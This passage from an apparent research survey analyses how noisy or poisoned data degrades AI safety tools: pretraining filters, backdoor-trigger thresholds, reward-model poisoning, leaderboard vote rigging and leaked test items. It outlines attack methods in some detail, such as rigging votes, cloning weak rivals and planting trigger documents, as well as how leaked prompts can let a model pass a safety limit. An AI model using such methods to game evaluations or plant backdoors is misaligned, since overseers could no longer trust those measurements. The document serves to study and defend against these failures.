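These results fit the gradual column of the table better than the abrupt one. They also confirm that stricter targets make a cut-off more fragile. None of the datasets involved language models, but the argument depends only on the order of the scores.

When the target false-alarm rate was 1%, the actual rate in Bashari and colleagues' tests fell to 0.4% with 5% contamination. Users could easily mistake this failure for an improvement, because they would have seen fewer false alarms while the detector missed more outliers.

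A developer can repair the cut-off with few labels by checking the highest-scoring calibration items. Bashari and colleagues had the top 50 labelled and removed only the real outliers, which recovered all the lost detections at 1% contamination and most of them at 5%. Deleting the highest-scoring 5% of the data without checking it also removed harmless items and raised false alarms to 3.6%, more than three times the 1% target. Using 50 randomly chosen items as a clean calibration set caught nothing at that target, because 50 items are too few to estimate the 99th percentile.

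In the example with 10,000 items and 100 mislabelled ones, removing the 50 highest-scoring items would bring contamination back to about 0.5% and restore almost complete detection. A random check of 50 items would find an average of 0.5 mislabelled items.

### Pretraining filters

Data filters use the same kind of detector to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. If a filter discards a fixed share of all documents, the ceiling α/c applies to it too. For example, if 2% of the documents in a dataset are bad, a filter that discards 1% of the dataset can catch at most half of them.

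In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens after filtering out biology text that could help someone build a weapon. Their two-stage filter sends documents with at least two terms from a list to a classifier, which decides whether to discard them. The stricter version discards all such documents without consulting the classifier, which removed 8.42% of the main training data. The filtered models showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on biothreat-related text, more than ten times as many as earlier post-training safeguards withstood.

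Filters of this kind flag many harmless documents so that they miss few hazardous ones. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the *Deep Ignorance* classifier catches 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous.

The share of bad documents that two detectors catch depends on how a developer combines them. Suppose each detector catches 90% and their errors are independent. If the developer removes only documents that both detectors flag, as in a two-stage filter, the pair catches 81%. Removing every document that at least one detector flags raises this to 99% but also discards more good text.

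In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used the second approach to filter 600 billion tokens. They scored each text with two classifiers and kept the higher, more cautious score. The classifiers' errors were probably not independent, because one classifier learned from labels that a language model had produced with a scoring prompt, and the other was a language model using the same prompt. If the prompt left out some kind of harm, both could miss it.

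### Filters with noisy labels

Shilov and colleagues tested what happens when a filter misses some of the data it should remove. They trained a model of 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the knowledge to remove. When the filter caught all the Spanish, the model predicted Spanish text very poorly. When the filter missed even a few Spanish stories, the model's predictions improved quickly. Most of the protection was therefore lost at low miss rates, whereas the damage from random label flips in preference training accelerates as more labels are flipped.

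Their alternative kept the Spanish stories but reserved a small part of the network for Spanish. They let the labelled Spanish stories change only that part, and deleted it after training. Protection declined more slowly as the share of unlabelled Spanish grew, because the unlabelled stories also mostly changed the reserved part. The method made the model somewhat worse at English, and in a larger test on Wikipedia it slowed general learning by 6%.

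Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, flipped a filter's labels at random. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed individual medical tokens instead of whole documents. They measured success by how much less computing power an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as the filtered one. Without added errors, it would need about 7,000 times less to match their largest model (1.8 billion parameters) with token filtering, and 30 times less with document filtering.

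With flipped labels, the factor followed a power law for models with up to 521 million parameters. Small increases in the error rate did great damage at first and progressively less after that. Going from 1% to 2% errors changes the factor by the same proportion as going from 10% to 20%. The experiment could not cover the lowest error rates, because even the best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens. Flipped labels do damage here both by letting medical tokens through and by removing useful ones.

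A lower cut-off, which removes more text, can compensate for a poor classifier. Rathi and Radford discarded between 3% and 50% of tokens and found that stricter filters removed proportionally more medical knowledge than other knowledge. Large enough models could relearn the other knowledge from the remaining text, but general performance was worse at any given size.

In another experiment, token-level classifiers trained on a weaker classifier's labels became more accurate than that classifier, while document-level classifiers became less accurate. One plausible explanation is that the token-level classifiers had many more labels to learn from, so chance errors were more likely to average out. Their training set had 8.2 million labelled tokens from 128,000 documents.

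### The last few bad documents

Whether a filter that catches 99% is much better than one that catches 90% depends on how harm grows with the number of documents left. Suppose a training set contains 10,000 bad documents:

| Share caught | Documents left | Harm left, if proportional | Harm left, if it takes 200 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 | 10% | all |
| 97.5% | 250 | 2.5% | all |
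| 99% | 100 | 1% | none |

If harm is proportional to the number of harmful documents that remain, raising the share removed from 90% to 99% prevents only another 9% of the original harm, and the money might do more good elsewhere. If harm occurs only when a certain number remain, the same improvement prevents all of it, and money spent on a filter that reaches only 97.5% is wasted. Souly and colleagues' backdoor had such a threshold, since it worked with 250 planted documents but not with 100. A filter for hazardous biology would probably miss those documents, since they don't have to mention biology.

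If harm depends on the number of bad documents that get past a filter, a fixed catch rate protects less as datasets grow and contain more bad documents. To leave at most k of B bad documents, a filter must catch at least a fraction 1 − k/B of them. Leaving at most 100 requires a 99% catch rate when there are 10,000 bad documents and a 99.99% catch rate when there are a million.

Dangerous knowledge probably lies between the two extremes. The steep early losses in both noise experiments suggest that a model learns much from the first few documents that get past the filter, so catching the last few percent matters more than it would if harm were proportional to the number missed. But neither experiment found a minimum number of documents that the model needed to learn anything.

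Rathi and Radford found that filtering with the same classifier became more effective as models grew from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, even though the larger models were trained on more text and therefore on more documents that the filter had missed. They warn that the trend could reverse if much larger models learn dangerous skills from only a few examples.

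## Evaluations and leaderboards with corrupted votes or leaked test items

Most evaluations use a model's score to rank it on a leaderboard or to decide whether it passes a safety test. Bad data usually changes the score gradually, but the rank or verdict changes abruptly when the score crosses another model's score or a fixed limit.

### From votes to ranks

On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard now called LMArena, a user types a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the user votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The operators turn the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which also converts preference labels into reward-model scores. They choose the scores that make the recorded votes most probable and rank the models by score. With these scores, each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number.

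Suppose A beats B by 503 votes to 497. The gap between their scores is the logarithm of the odds, ln(503/497) = 0.012, so A ranks first. If four votes flip from A to B, the gap becomes −0.004 and B ranks first, although A's win rate has fallen only from 50.3% to 49.9%.

The share of votes that must be flipped to reverse a ranking depends on the size of the lead. Here it is slightly more than 0.3%, while a model that wins 55% of the votes stays ahead even if almost 5% of all votes are flipped against it.

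### Two votes out of 57,477

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) examines how few votes an analyst would have to remove to change a leaderboard. On Chatbot Arena, removing two of 57,477 votes (0.003%) moved GPT-4-1106-preview into first place, ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. Removing three changed which models were in the top five.

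There are 1.65 billion ways to remove two votes and about 32 trillion ways to remove three, so nobody can try them all. The researchers used a shortcut:

1. Fit the scores to all the votes.
2. Take two closely ranked models and use a derivative to estimate how the gap between them would change if each vote counted slightly less.
3. Remove the votes that do most to keep the leader ahead, up to a chosen share.
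4. Refit the scores to the remaining votes and see whether the order has changed.

The method starts with the pair whose scores are closest and stops at the first reversal. With about 50,000 votes, this takes less than three minutes on a personal computer. The last step is exact, so every reversal the method reports is real, but it can miss some.

Both decisive votes on Chatbot Arena were upsets, in which GPT-4-1106-preview lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Upsets affect scores most because each model's predicted wins must equal its actual wins. If a model had a 95% chance of winning and lost, removing that vote cuts its predicted wins by 0.95 but leaves its actual wins unchanged, so its score has to rise. Removing a loss to an equal opponent cuts its predicted wins by only 0.5.

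Other leaderboards were sturdier. The last column of this table treats models with overlapping confidence intervals as tied and counts the votes whose removal changes the group in first place:

| Leaderboard (judges) | Votes | Removed to change the top model | Removed to change the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (people) | 57,477 | 2 (0.003%) | 29 (0.05%) |
| Chatbot Arena (language model) | 49,938 | 9 (0.02%) | 75 (0.15%) |
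| Vision Arena (people) | 29,845 | 28 (0.09%) | 125 (0.42%) |
| WebDev Arena (people) | 10,501 | 18 (0.17%) | 160 (1.5%) |
| Search Arena (people) | 24,469 | 61 (0.25%) | 25 (0.10%) |
| MT-bench (people) | 3,355 | 92 (2.7%) | 92 (2.7%) |

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more robust because experts judged the answers to 80 carefully designed questions. Expert judges can't be the whole reason, since changing the top model still required removing 1.7% of votes in a version judged by a language model. MT-bench also compares only six models, which leaves more room for a clear leader, and the researchers found that fragility depends on the gap between scores. The problem also occurs outside AI. Removing 17 of 109,892 games changed the top team in a Bradley-Terry ranking of the NBA.

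Removing votes at random does much less harm. When the researchers randomly removed 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes, the top model stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. On every other leaderboard, the top model stayed first in all 100.

### Manipulated votes

An attacker can raise a model's rank by voting in matchups between other models. If every pair of models meets equally often, Bradley-Terry ranks them by total wins. Suppose each pair meets 100 times. B beats A by 52 to 48, A beats C by 70 to 30, and B beats C by 65 to 35. A then has 118 wins and B has 117, so A ranks above B despite losing to it. A false vote for C against B widens A's lead. Entering a second copy of C also widens it, to 188 wins against 182.

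Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, tested vote manipulation on a public set of about 100,000 LMArena votes covering 55 models. They added up to 10,000 votes, choosing each one for its effect on the target model's score. This raised models by up to 20 places, and 23 of the 55 rose by more than ten. A rise of two or three places often took fewer than 2,000 votes. A simpler strategy, voting for the target when it appeared and for the weaker model otherwise, raised models by up to 15 places.

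Two other attacks can raise a model's rank without dishonest votes. One is to add questions in an area where the model does unusually well. Extra prompts in Hungarian moved one model from 33rd to 18th, although every added vote copied a real user's verdict. The other is to enter copies of a rival that the model easily beats, which moved one model from 19th to 4th. Combining the two attacks raised a model by up to 45 places.

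The models easiest to move up the rankings had scores just below a cluster of other models. A small gain in score can lift a model past many others in a cluster, so its rank can jump suddenly even when its score rises smoothly. Where scores are far apart, the same gain may not change its rank.

The number of manipulated votes an attacker needs grows roughly in proportion to the size of the leaderboard, according to Fleisig and colleagues. The effect of these votes therefore depends on their share of the total, as it does for any average. That share can be tiny if the attacker wants only a small gain. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) simulated attacks on about 1.7 million votes for 129 models and improved models' ranks by adding only hundreds of votes, less than 0.1% of the total.

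That attack also used votes on every pair. If the site drew pairs evenly, a given model would appear in only about one pair in 65, so an attacker who voted only when the target appeared would have to skip most pairs. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) therefore counts an attacker's queries without votes as well as the votes. Fleisig and colleagues recommend stopping users from viewing many comparisons without voting. They also tried giving more weight to wins by strong models. This reduced the largest gain that entering copies produced from 15 places to 8, but raised the average gain from 2.74 to 2.81.

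### Leaked test items

When test questions leak into training data, a model can score well by remembering the answers. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, trained models from scratch and inserted questions from seven multiple-choice tests at random points in the text. These are the percentages the models answered correctly, by how often each question appeared:

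| Parameters | Never | 4 times | 12 times | 32 times | 144 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 80.7 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 89.2 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 93.0 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 91.9 | 95.4 |

Accuracy rises gradually with the number of copies of the leaked test items, with no threshold. In the largest model, the first four copies add almost four points each, the next eight add about two each, and later copies add less and less. In the smallest model, accuracy rises by one to one and a half points per copy up to 32 copies and then levels off.

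Scores rose much more abruptly on questions that require a written solution. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) put between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems, into the training text of models with 34 to 344 million parameters (*Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*). With 0 to 10 copies, the models solved almost nothing. At about 100 copies, their scores jumped to the ceiling. The researchers trained one model per setting and tested only one level between 10 and 100 copies, so the exact shape of the jump is uncertain.

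The difference is likely due to the length of the answer. In a multiple-choice test, the model only has to assign the right option a higher probability than the others. To reproduce a memorised solution, it has to get a long series of tokens right. If each token is right with probability s, the model reproduces a 200-token solution without error with probability s²⁰⁰, which is 2% for s = 0.98, 13% for 0.99 and 82% for 0.999. Memorisation can therefore improve steadily while the score stays near zero and then rises sharply. The measurements fit this explanation, because a single copy of the test made its solutions much more predictable to the models without raising their scores.

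One hundred copies is also a lot of leakage, about 140 million tokens or 2% of the largest model's training text. Smaller leaks matter more in fine-tuning. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), adding three copies of six tests to 10,000 clean examples gave an average score of 53.3%, compared with 42.5% for 15,000 clean examples. Training on 1.2 million clean examples gave 61.2%, so the leak raised the score more than half as much as using eighty times as much clean data.

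Later training can undo much of a leak's effect on test scores. Bordt and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on four copies of several tests, which raised its scores by 17 points on average. Training for another 13% of the remaining time removed 87% of that gain. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) confirmed that the effect of leaked questions fades, but found that 144 copies still had a measurable effect after much more training. A leak near the end of training therefore distorts scores more than the same leak at the start.

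Rewording test questions exposes pure memorisation. When Schaeffer and colleagues rephrased the MATH problems or changed their numbers, the contaminated models' scores fell back to almost zero. Rewording is less useful when models have trained on near-copies of the questions. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) fine-tuned models on 10,000 examples containing four reworded copies of each question it included, which it estimated to be the natural rate. On one reasoning test, this raised all three models' scores even on questions whose near-copies they had not seen. A test can therefore overstate general ability even if none of its questions leaked word for word.

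### Whether leaks change the order

A leak that helps every model equally raises all the scores but doesn't change the ranking. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared 47 public models on the original and paraphrased versions of four tests. The rankings on the two versions had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. In a simulation, the order didn't change much until leaks gave half the models an advantage of about 16 percentage points on half the questions. The measured advantage was below 3.5 points in 95% of cases.

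The result is reassuring about the ranking as a whole, but it is weak evidence about which model is best, because swapping the top two of 47 models would still leave the correlation at 0.9999. The models are also fairly old, from families such as Llama 2 and Qwen1.5, and newer ones seem to differ more in what has leaked.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) let four recent base models (models without later fine-tuning) keep writing after they had answered a test question. Some went on to write out other questions from the same test, with the answers. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%. The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 tests, counting every leaked question as wrong:

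| Base model | Original average | Leaked questions counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.95 | 76.48 |

ERNIE falls from first to last. But this correction is harsh, because the model could have answered some leaked questions without having seen them. If each model regains the same fraction of the credit it lost, ERNIE is last when that fraction is below 52% and first when it is above 65%. The other models average about 80%, so a fraction above 65% is quite plausible, and the table isn't enough to determine which model is best. The ranking depends sharply on this fraction, even though the scores change only gradually with it.

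### Errors by model judges

Many evaluations use a language model to mark the answers. Its mistakes distort scores in a predictable way, as Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) set out in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*:

measured accuracy = J × true accuracy + share of wrong answers accepted,

where J is Youden's index. If a judge rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 30% of wrong ones, J is 0.6. A model with a true accuracy of 50% gets 60%, and one with 90% gets 84%. The judge flatters weak models and penalises strong ones, but keeps them in order as long as its error rates are the same for all of them.

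An LLM judge can rank two models in the wrong order if it judges one model's answers less accurately than the other's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compares two models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but one judge put Gemma 12.7 points behind (95% interval 7.9 to 17.3 points behind). The judge's J, the rate at which it accepts right answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones, was 0.38 for Qwen but only 0.09 for Gemma, so it could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones.

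Correcting the scores with a single pair of error rates for both models made the comparison less accurate, putting Gemma 33 points behind. Dividing by a small J magnifies any mistake in the assumed rates. A different method, calibrated separately on human-checked answers from each model, put Gemma ahead by 14.9 points, three times its true lead. A developer who compares models with an automatic judge should first check the judge's error rates on each model.

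### Pass or fail against a fixed limit

Safety evaluations often compare a system's rate of harmful answers with a limit. AILuminate, a benchmark from the AI benchmarking organisation MLCommons, gives its top grade, "Excellent", to systems that break its rules in fewer than 0.1% of responses. Fine-tuned safety models judge the responses, and the *AILuminate* report lists uncertainty about their verdicts among the benchmark's limitations.

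A strict limit leaves very little room for such errors. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, show that an imperfect judge shifts the right limit to

FPR + (TPR − FPR) × true limit,

where TPR is the share of harmful responses the judge flags and FPR is the share of harmless ones it flags. Take a true limit of 0.1% and a judge that flags 90% of harmful responses and 1% of harmless ones. A perfectly safe model would score 1%, ten times the uncorrected limit. The corrected limit is 1.09%, only 0.09 points above the perfect score.

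Developers can estimate the judge's error rates from human labels, but Feng and colleagues subtract a margin from the limit to allow for uncertainty in those estimates. By their formula, developers would need about 34,000 human-labelled harmless responses to give even a perfect model a 50% chance of passing this test at 95% confidence. People could reach the same confidence by checking 3,000 of the model's own responses and finding none harmful. Judges are more useful when the limit is looser.

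Leaked prompts can turn a fail into a pass. Suppose the limit is 5% harmful answers, a model's true rate is 6%, and it has learned to answer every leaked prompt safely:

| Prompts leaked | Expected measured rate | Chance of passing, 1,000 prompts | Chance of passing, 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.0% | 10% | under 0.1% |
| 10% | 5.4% | 31% | 4% |
| 20% | 4.8% | 65% | 83% |
| 30% | 4.2% | 91% | over 99.9% |

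The measured rate falls linearly as more prompts leak, and the verdict changes when about 17% (1 − 5/6) have leaked. The change is more abrupt in a larger test because using more prompts reduces chance variation in the measured rate. A larger test is therefore more likely to catch this model when the leak is below about 17%, and less likely to when it is above.

Anthropic's February 2026 safety policy puts less emphasis on yes-or-no capability thresholds and more on overall assessments of risk, according to *Section 2: RSP Evaluations*, a summary of part of an Anthropic system card.

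### Confidence intervals and ties

One reply to these results is that nobody should take tiny differences seriously. With 1,000 votes, a win rate of 50.3% has a 95% interval from 47.2% to 53.4%, so a careful leaderboard operator would report the 503–497 result as a tie. If the result were reversed, it would still be reported as a tie.

Treating models as tied when their confidence intervals overlap largely protects a leaderboard from unplanned errors, and it also helps against deliberate ones. On Chatbot Arena, Huang and colleagues had to remove 29 votes to change the top group under this method, compared with 2 without it. But 29 votes are still only 0.05% of the total, and on Search Arena the interval-based ranking was more fragile than the ranking without intervals. A few votes can still create or remove a tie by changing whether two intervals overlap.

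Intervals do not account for errors that all bias a result in the same direction. In Fiedler's biology comparison, the interval lay entirely on the wrong side of zero, and adding questions would only have narrowed it around the wrong answer.

A pass-or-fail test can handle close results with a safety margin, as a leaderboard can with a tie. *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval* (2026), a study of quality control in manufacturing, shows that a product exactly at a fixed limit passes about half the time, even with a large sample. It proposes tightening the limit by an amount proportional to 1/√n, where n is the sample size. For a 5% limit and 1,000 prompts, a 95% margin would allow at most 38 harmful answers instead of 50. It would also fail more good models. A model with a true rate of 4% would pass about 40% of the time instead of 95%.

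The margin also gives some accidental protection against leaks. It would now take a leak of about 36%, rather than 17%, to give the model with a true rate of 6% an even chance of passing. With 10,000 prompts the margin is smaller, and a leak of 23% would be enough. Developers therefore need a separate allowance for leaks. A developer who thinks that up to 20% of the prompts may have leaked should first lower the limit from 5% to 4% (0.8 × 5%), however many prompts the test contains, and then subtract the margin for chance.

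## Why some tools fail abruptly and others gradually

Contamination weakens some safety tools from the first bad example but barely affects others until it reaches a certain level. The table gives one representative result for each of the seven kinds of tool. "Share" means the contamination fraction, and J is a grader's true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate.

| Tool | Contamination | Controlling quantity | Shape | Where decline begins | Study |
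|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference training | Random label flips | Share | Accelerating | Slow below 30%, steep above 40% | Gao and colleagues |
| Reinforcement learning with a grader | Random wrong verdicts | J | Gradual, then collapse | From the first errors; collapse between J = 0 and −0.1 | Rad and colleagues |
| Fine-tuning | Harmful answers among good ones | Mainly share | Flat, then rising | Between 5% and 25% for health advice, at up to 75% for code | Wang and colleagues |
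| Pretraining | Documents with a hidden trigger | Number | Threshold of unknown width | Between 100 and 250 documents | Souly and colleagues |
| Steering vectors | Swapped answers | Share | Accelerating | About 20% of pairs | Anderson and colleagues |
| Detector cut-offs | Harmful items labelled harmless | Share relative to the false-alarm target | Gradual, but abrupt for a near-perfect detector | From the first errors, or at the target rate | Bashari and colleagues |
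| Leaderboards | Removal of the most influential votes | Share relative to the lead | Smooth in score, sudden in rank | 2 of 57,477 votes | Huang and colleagues |

The error rates in three of these rows can be compared directly. Random preference flips, swapped steering answers and grading errors that are equally common in both directions all leave 1 − 2ε of the useful signal, where ε is the share of errors. The resulting damage is still hard to compare, because one study measured win rates, another measured the gap between two answers' scores, and a third measured the share of programming problems solved.

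The other numbers are even less comparable, because the leaderboard figure describes the worst possible choice of votes, while the steering figure describes pairs picked at random. Random errors change leaderboards much less than worst-case ones. Huang and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhao and colleagues in which replacing 10% of the votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places.

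Two datasets with the same share of wrong answer keys can also do different amounts of harm. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) separates active noisy labels, which are wrong answers the model can produce itself, from inactive ones, which it cannot. When a label is inactive, every attempt is marked wrong and the question has no effect on training. If 40% of a dataset's labels are inactive, those questions are wasted, whereas the same share of active labels can also teach the model wrong answers.

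### Signals that change sign

A training signal can shrink smoothly and still make the outcome change abruptly, because its sign determines the direction of training. A faulty grader is the clearest case. In Rad and colleagues' equation, the signal barely changes between J = 0.01 and J = −0.01, but the long-run outcome switches from all good answers to all bad ones.

The change looks sharper with longer training. Near J = 0, the final share of bad answers depends almost entirely on J multiplied by training time. With ten times as much training, a J of 0.01 therefore has the same effect that a J of 0.1 had before, and the range of J that leaves a model between the two extremes is ten times narrower.

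A penalty for moving away from the starting model stops this narrowing. Rad and colleagues' formula for the long-run balance implies that the slope at J = 0 is proportional to η/β, where η is the learning rate and β is the strength of the penalty, so halving β doubles the slope.

Preference labels have the same kind of boundary when 50% of them are flipped. Random errors rarely flip half the labels in a whole dataset, but an attacker can flip more than half of the labels on the few comparisons that contain a trigger.

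### Stages that respond late

In RLHF, a poisoned reward model may not visibly affect the final model until the reward model's bias is large enough. In Rando and Tramèr's main experiment, backdooring the final model took about ten times as much poisoned data as corrupting the reward model.

How abruptly the behaviour then appears depends on how common it was initially. Suppose the reward model's score advantage for harmful answers grows in proportion to the dose of poison. By the odds formula for preference training, if one answer in a thousand is harmful initially, raising the harmful share to 90% takes 1.9 times the dose that raises it to 10%. If one in a million is harmful initially, it takes only 1.4 times the dose. Rarer behaviours therefore need more poison to appear, but a smaller relative increase then makes them dominant.

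Extra training or poisoned fine-tuning data can lower this kind of threshold. The curve stays smooth at every setting, so the threshold is not a phase transition.

### Rules that need enough examples

A model needs a minimum number of examples to learn the rule that links a trigger to a behaviour. In Souly and colleagues' language-switching experiments, the models ignored phrases that resembled the trigger, which suggests that they had learned a specific rule and not just deteriorated.

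The rise may be steep because a backdoor requires two skills, recognising the trigger and producing the behaviour. If a few examples make each skill 30% reliable, and the two are independent, the backdoor works 9% of the time. If more examples make each 80% reliable, it works 64% of the time. Nobody has measured the two skills separately, so this is only a plausible explanation.

The minimum varies with the behaviour, and it could also fall as models grow. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained probes on models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and found that probes on larger models often needed fewer positive examples, though the trend was uneven. If planted rules follow the same pattern, larger models would be easier to poison. Souly and colleagues found no such change between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, but they tested no document counts between 100 and 250, so they would have missed a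 fall from 240 to 120.

### Ranks, cut-offs and most likely answers

Some thresholds come from a tool's last step, which turns a continuous quantity into a category, such as a leaderboard rank. Two votes decided first place on Chatbot Arena because the gap between the two leading models was tiny. A shortage of votes does not explain the result, since Huang and colleagues note that one of the two had taken part in more comparisons than any other model on the site.

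Recording only a model's most likely answer has a similar effect. If the model can only refuse a prompt or give a harmful answer, and the probability of a harmful answer rises from 45% to 55%, the recorded result changes from a refusal to a harmful answer. A test that samples many answers would show a rise of ten percentage points.

A cut-off can magnify a change without making it discontinuous. When Tyagi and Heimersheim doubled their positive examples with synthetic ones, their best probes' AUROC, which measures the whole ranking, rose by 0.026, while the share of positives caught at a 1% false-alarm rate rose by 0.104.

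The two measures can even move in opposite directions. The researchers also tested spam probes on text messages after training them on emails. With ten or fewer positive examples, adding many negative ones raised AUROC by 0.012 but lowered the share of spam caught by 0.031.

### Competing explanations

A model can sometimes fit its training data in two ways, and changing the data mixture can make one replace the other. Wang and colleagues' account of emergent misalignment suggests such a competition between a malicious character, which fits bad health advice, and a helpful one, which fits good advice. If the model had to settle on a single character, broad misalignment would appear suddenly once the malicious one fit the data better. However, the evidence for a sudden switch is weak, because the internal feature linked to toxic characters became more active before the misalignment score rose.

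The best-documented takeover involves useful data. Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into web text, and they explain the threshold they found as a competition for the model's limited capacity. Every biography is equally common, so storing any one of them reduces the model's error by about the same amount. Web text has diminishing returns because the model learns its most useful patterns first. As long as the last unit of capacity reduces error more when used for web text, the model does best by storing no biographies.

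A simplified calculation shows how quickly a model can start storing biographies. Suppose the error on web text is proportional to capacity raised to the power −0.3, and biographies first become worth storing when they make up 30% of the training mixture. At 40%, the best allocation gives them 29% of the model's capacity. If all the biographies fit into that space, the model goes from storing none to storing all of them as their share rises from 30% to 40%.

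Gu and colleagues found that the critical share falls as a power law with model size. They also made memorisation possible at low shares by randomly discarding some biographies, so that each remaining one appeared more often. If planted falsehoods behave the same way, an attacker with a fixed amount of text would do better to repeat a few falsehoods than to plant many.

Competition can produce gradual change as well as thresholds. In Clarke and colleagues' regression model of the German backdoor, the task and the trigger each account for part of the behaviour, and their shares shift smoothly as clean data is added. A sudden takeover by one of them requires something that keeps both from contributing, such as limited capacity.

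### Thresholds made by the metric

Language models sometimes seem to acquire abilities suddenly as they get larger, and researchers call these abilities emergent. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. The same argument applies to sudden failures.

Suppose an agent must complete 20 steps in a row, and that growing contamination steadily lowers its reliability on each step. If failures are independent, the chance of completing the whole task is the reliability to the power of 20:

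| Reliability per step | Average failures in 20 steps | Whole task succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 82% |
| 0.97 | 0.6 | 54% |
| 0.95 | 1.0 | 36% |
| 0.93 | 1.4 | 23% |
| 0.90 | 2.0 | 12% |

Reliability falls by 9 percentage points, while the success rate falls by 70. The average number of failures rises in proportion to the loss of reliability, so a graph of that average would show no sudden change. The success rate falls more steeply on longer tasks. On a task of 100 steps, it would drop from 37% to 5% by the time reliability reached 0.97.

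Schaeffer and colleagues found that on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, both of which give no credit for a nearly correct answer. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of wrong tokens, the jumps became smooth improvements. Testing on more problems also showed that small models that had seemed to score zero did slightly better than chance.

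Researchers have also created sudden jumps on purpose by changing how they measured performance. They trained a series of small networks to reconstruct images, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the images whose error was below a chosen cut-off, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly.

Other researchers dispute how widely this explanation applies. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored two multiple-choice exams with continuous measures, including the probability of the right answer. Performance still began to improve only once the model's pretraining loss (its error at predicting text) fell below a certain level. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports discontinuous changes in internal measurements of the model.

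*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, criticises the statistic behind part of the BIG-Bench analysis. The statistic divides the total range of the scores by a typical step between neighbouring models. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get a value of 8.5, too low to count as emergence despite the jump from 20% to 90%.

The all-or-nothing metric may still be the one that matters. If an agent transfers money or changes a patient's prescription, 18 correct steps out of 20 may be no better than none. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric depends on what people care about, and they do not claim that real emergence is impossible. A fall from 82% to 12% is a real loss to anyone who relies on the agent, but it is not evidence that the model itself changed suddenly. A developer who measured reliability per step could have predicted the fall.

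Alignment may have no good continuous measure. Rao and colleagues point out that language model judges give coarse scores and that toxicity classifiers are often poorly calibrated. When the harmful answer is known in advance, the probability the model assigns to it is a better measure, but broad misalignment can take too many forms for this to work.

### Tests for a real transition

One way to tell a real transition from an apparent one is to plot a continuous measure, such as a probability or a loss, beside the pass rate. If only the pass rate changes abruptly, the choice of metric probably explains the apparent transition.

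The doses must also be closer together than the width of the suspected transition, and each dose needs several runs. Averages alone can mislead near a threshold. In Pallakonda and colleagues' agent experiments, four runs with the same data had an average backdoor success rate of 78%, but no run was within ten percentage points of that average.

The most demanding test is whether the change sharpens as the system grows. Physicists use this test because an exact phase transition usually exists only in an infinitely large system, and a finite one shows a rounded version of it. Majority voting is a simple example. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A, and chance flips some of the votes. The table gives the probability that A wins:

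| Votes flipped | 100 votes | 10,000 votes |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 66% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 34% | under 0.1% |

As the number of votes grows, the slope becomes a step at 50%. For a similar change in behaviour, the system that produces the behaviour has to grow, through a larger model, more training data or longer training. A larger test set also makes a pass-or-fail verdict switch more abruptly, but it doesn't change the model.

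The three best candidates for a transition compare as follows:

| Test | Grader errors, Rad and colleagues | Planted documents, Souly and colleagues | Biographies, Gu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous measure | No, problems solved | Yes, perplexity | Yes, validation loss |
| Fine steps | No, none between J = 0 and −0.1 | No, none between 100 and 250 | Yes, 5 percentage points for one model size |
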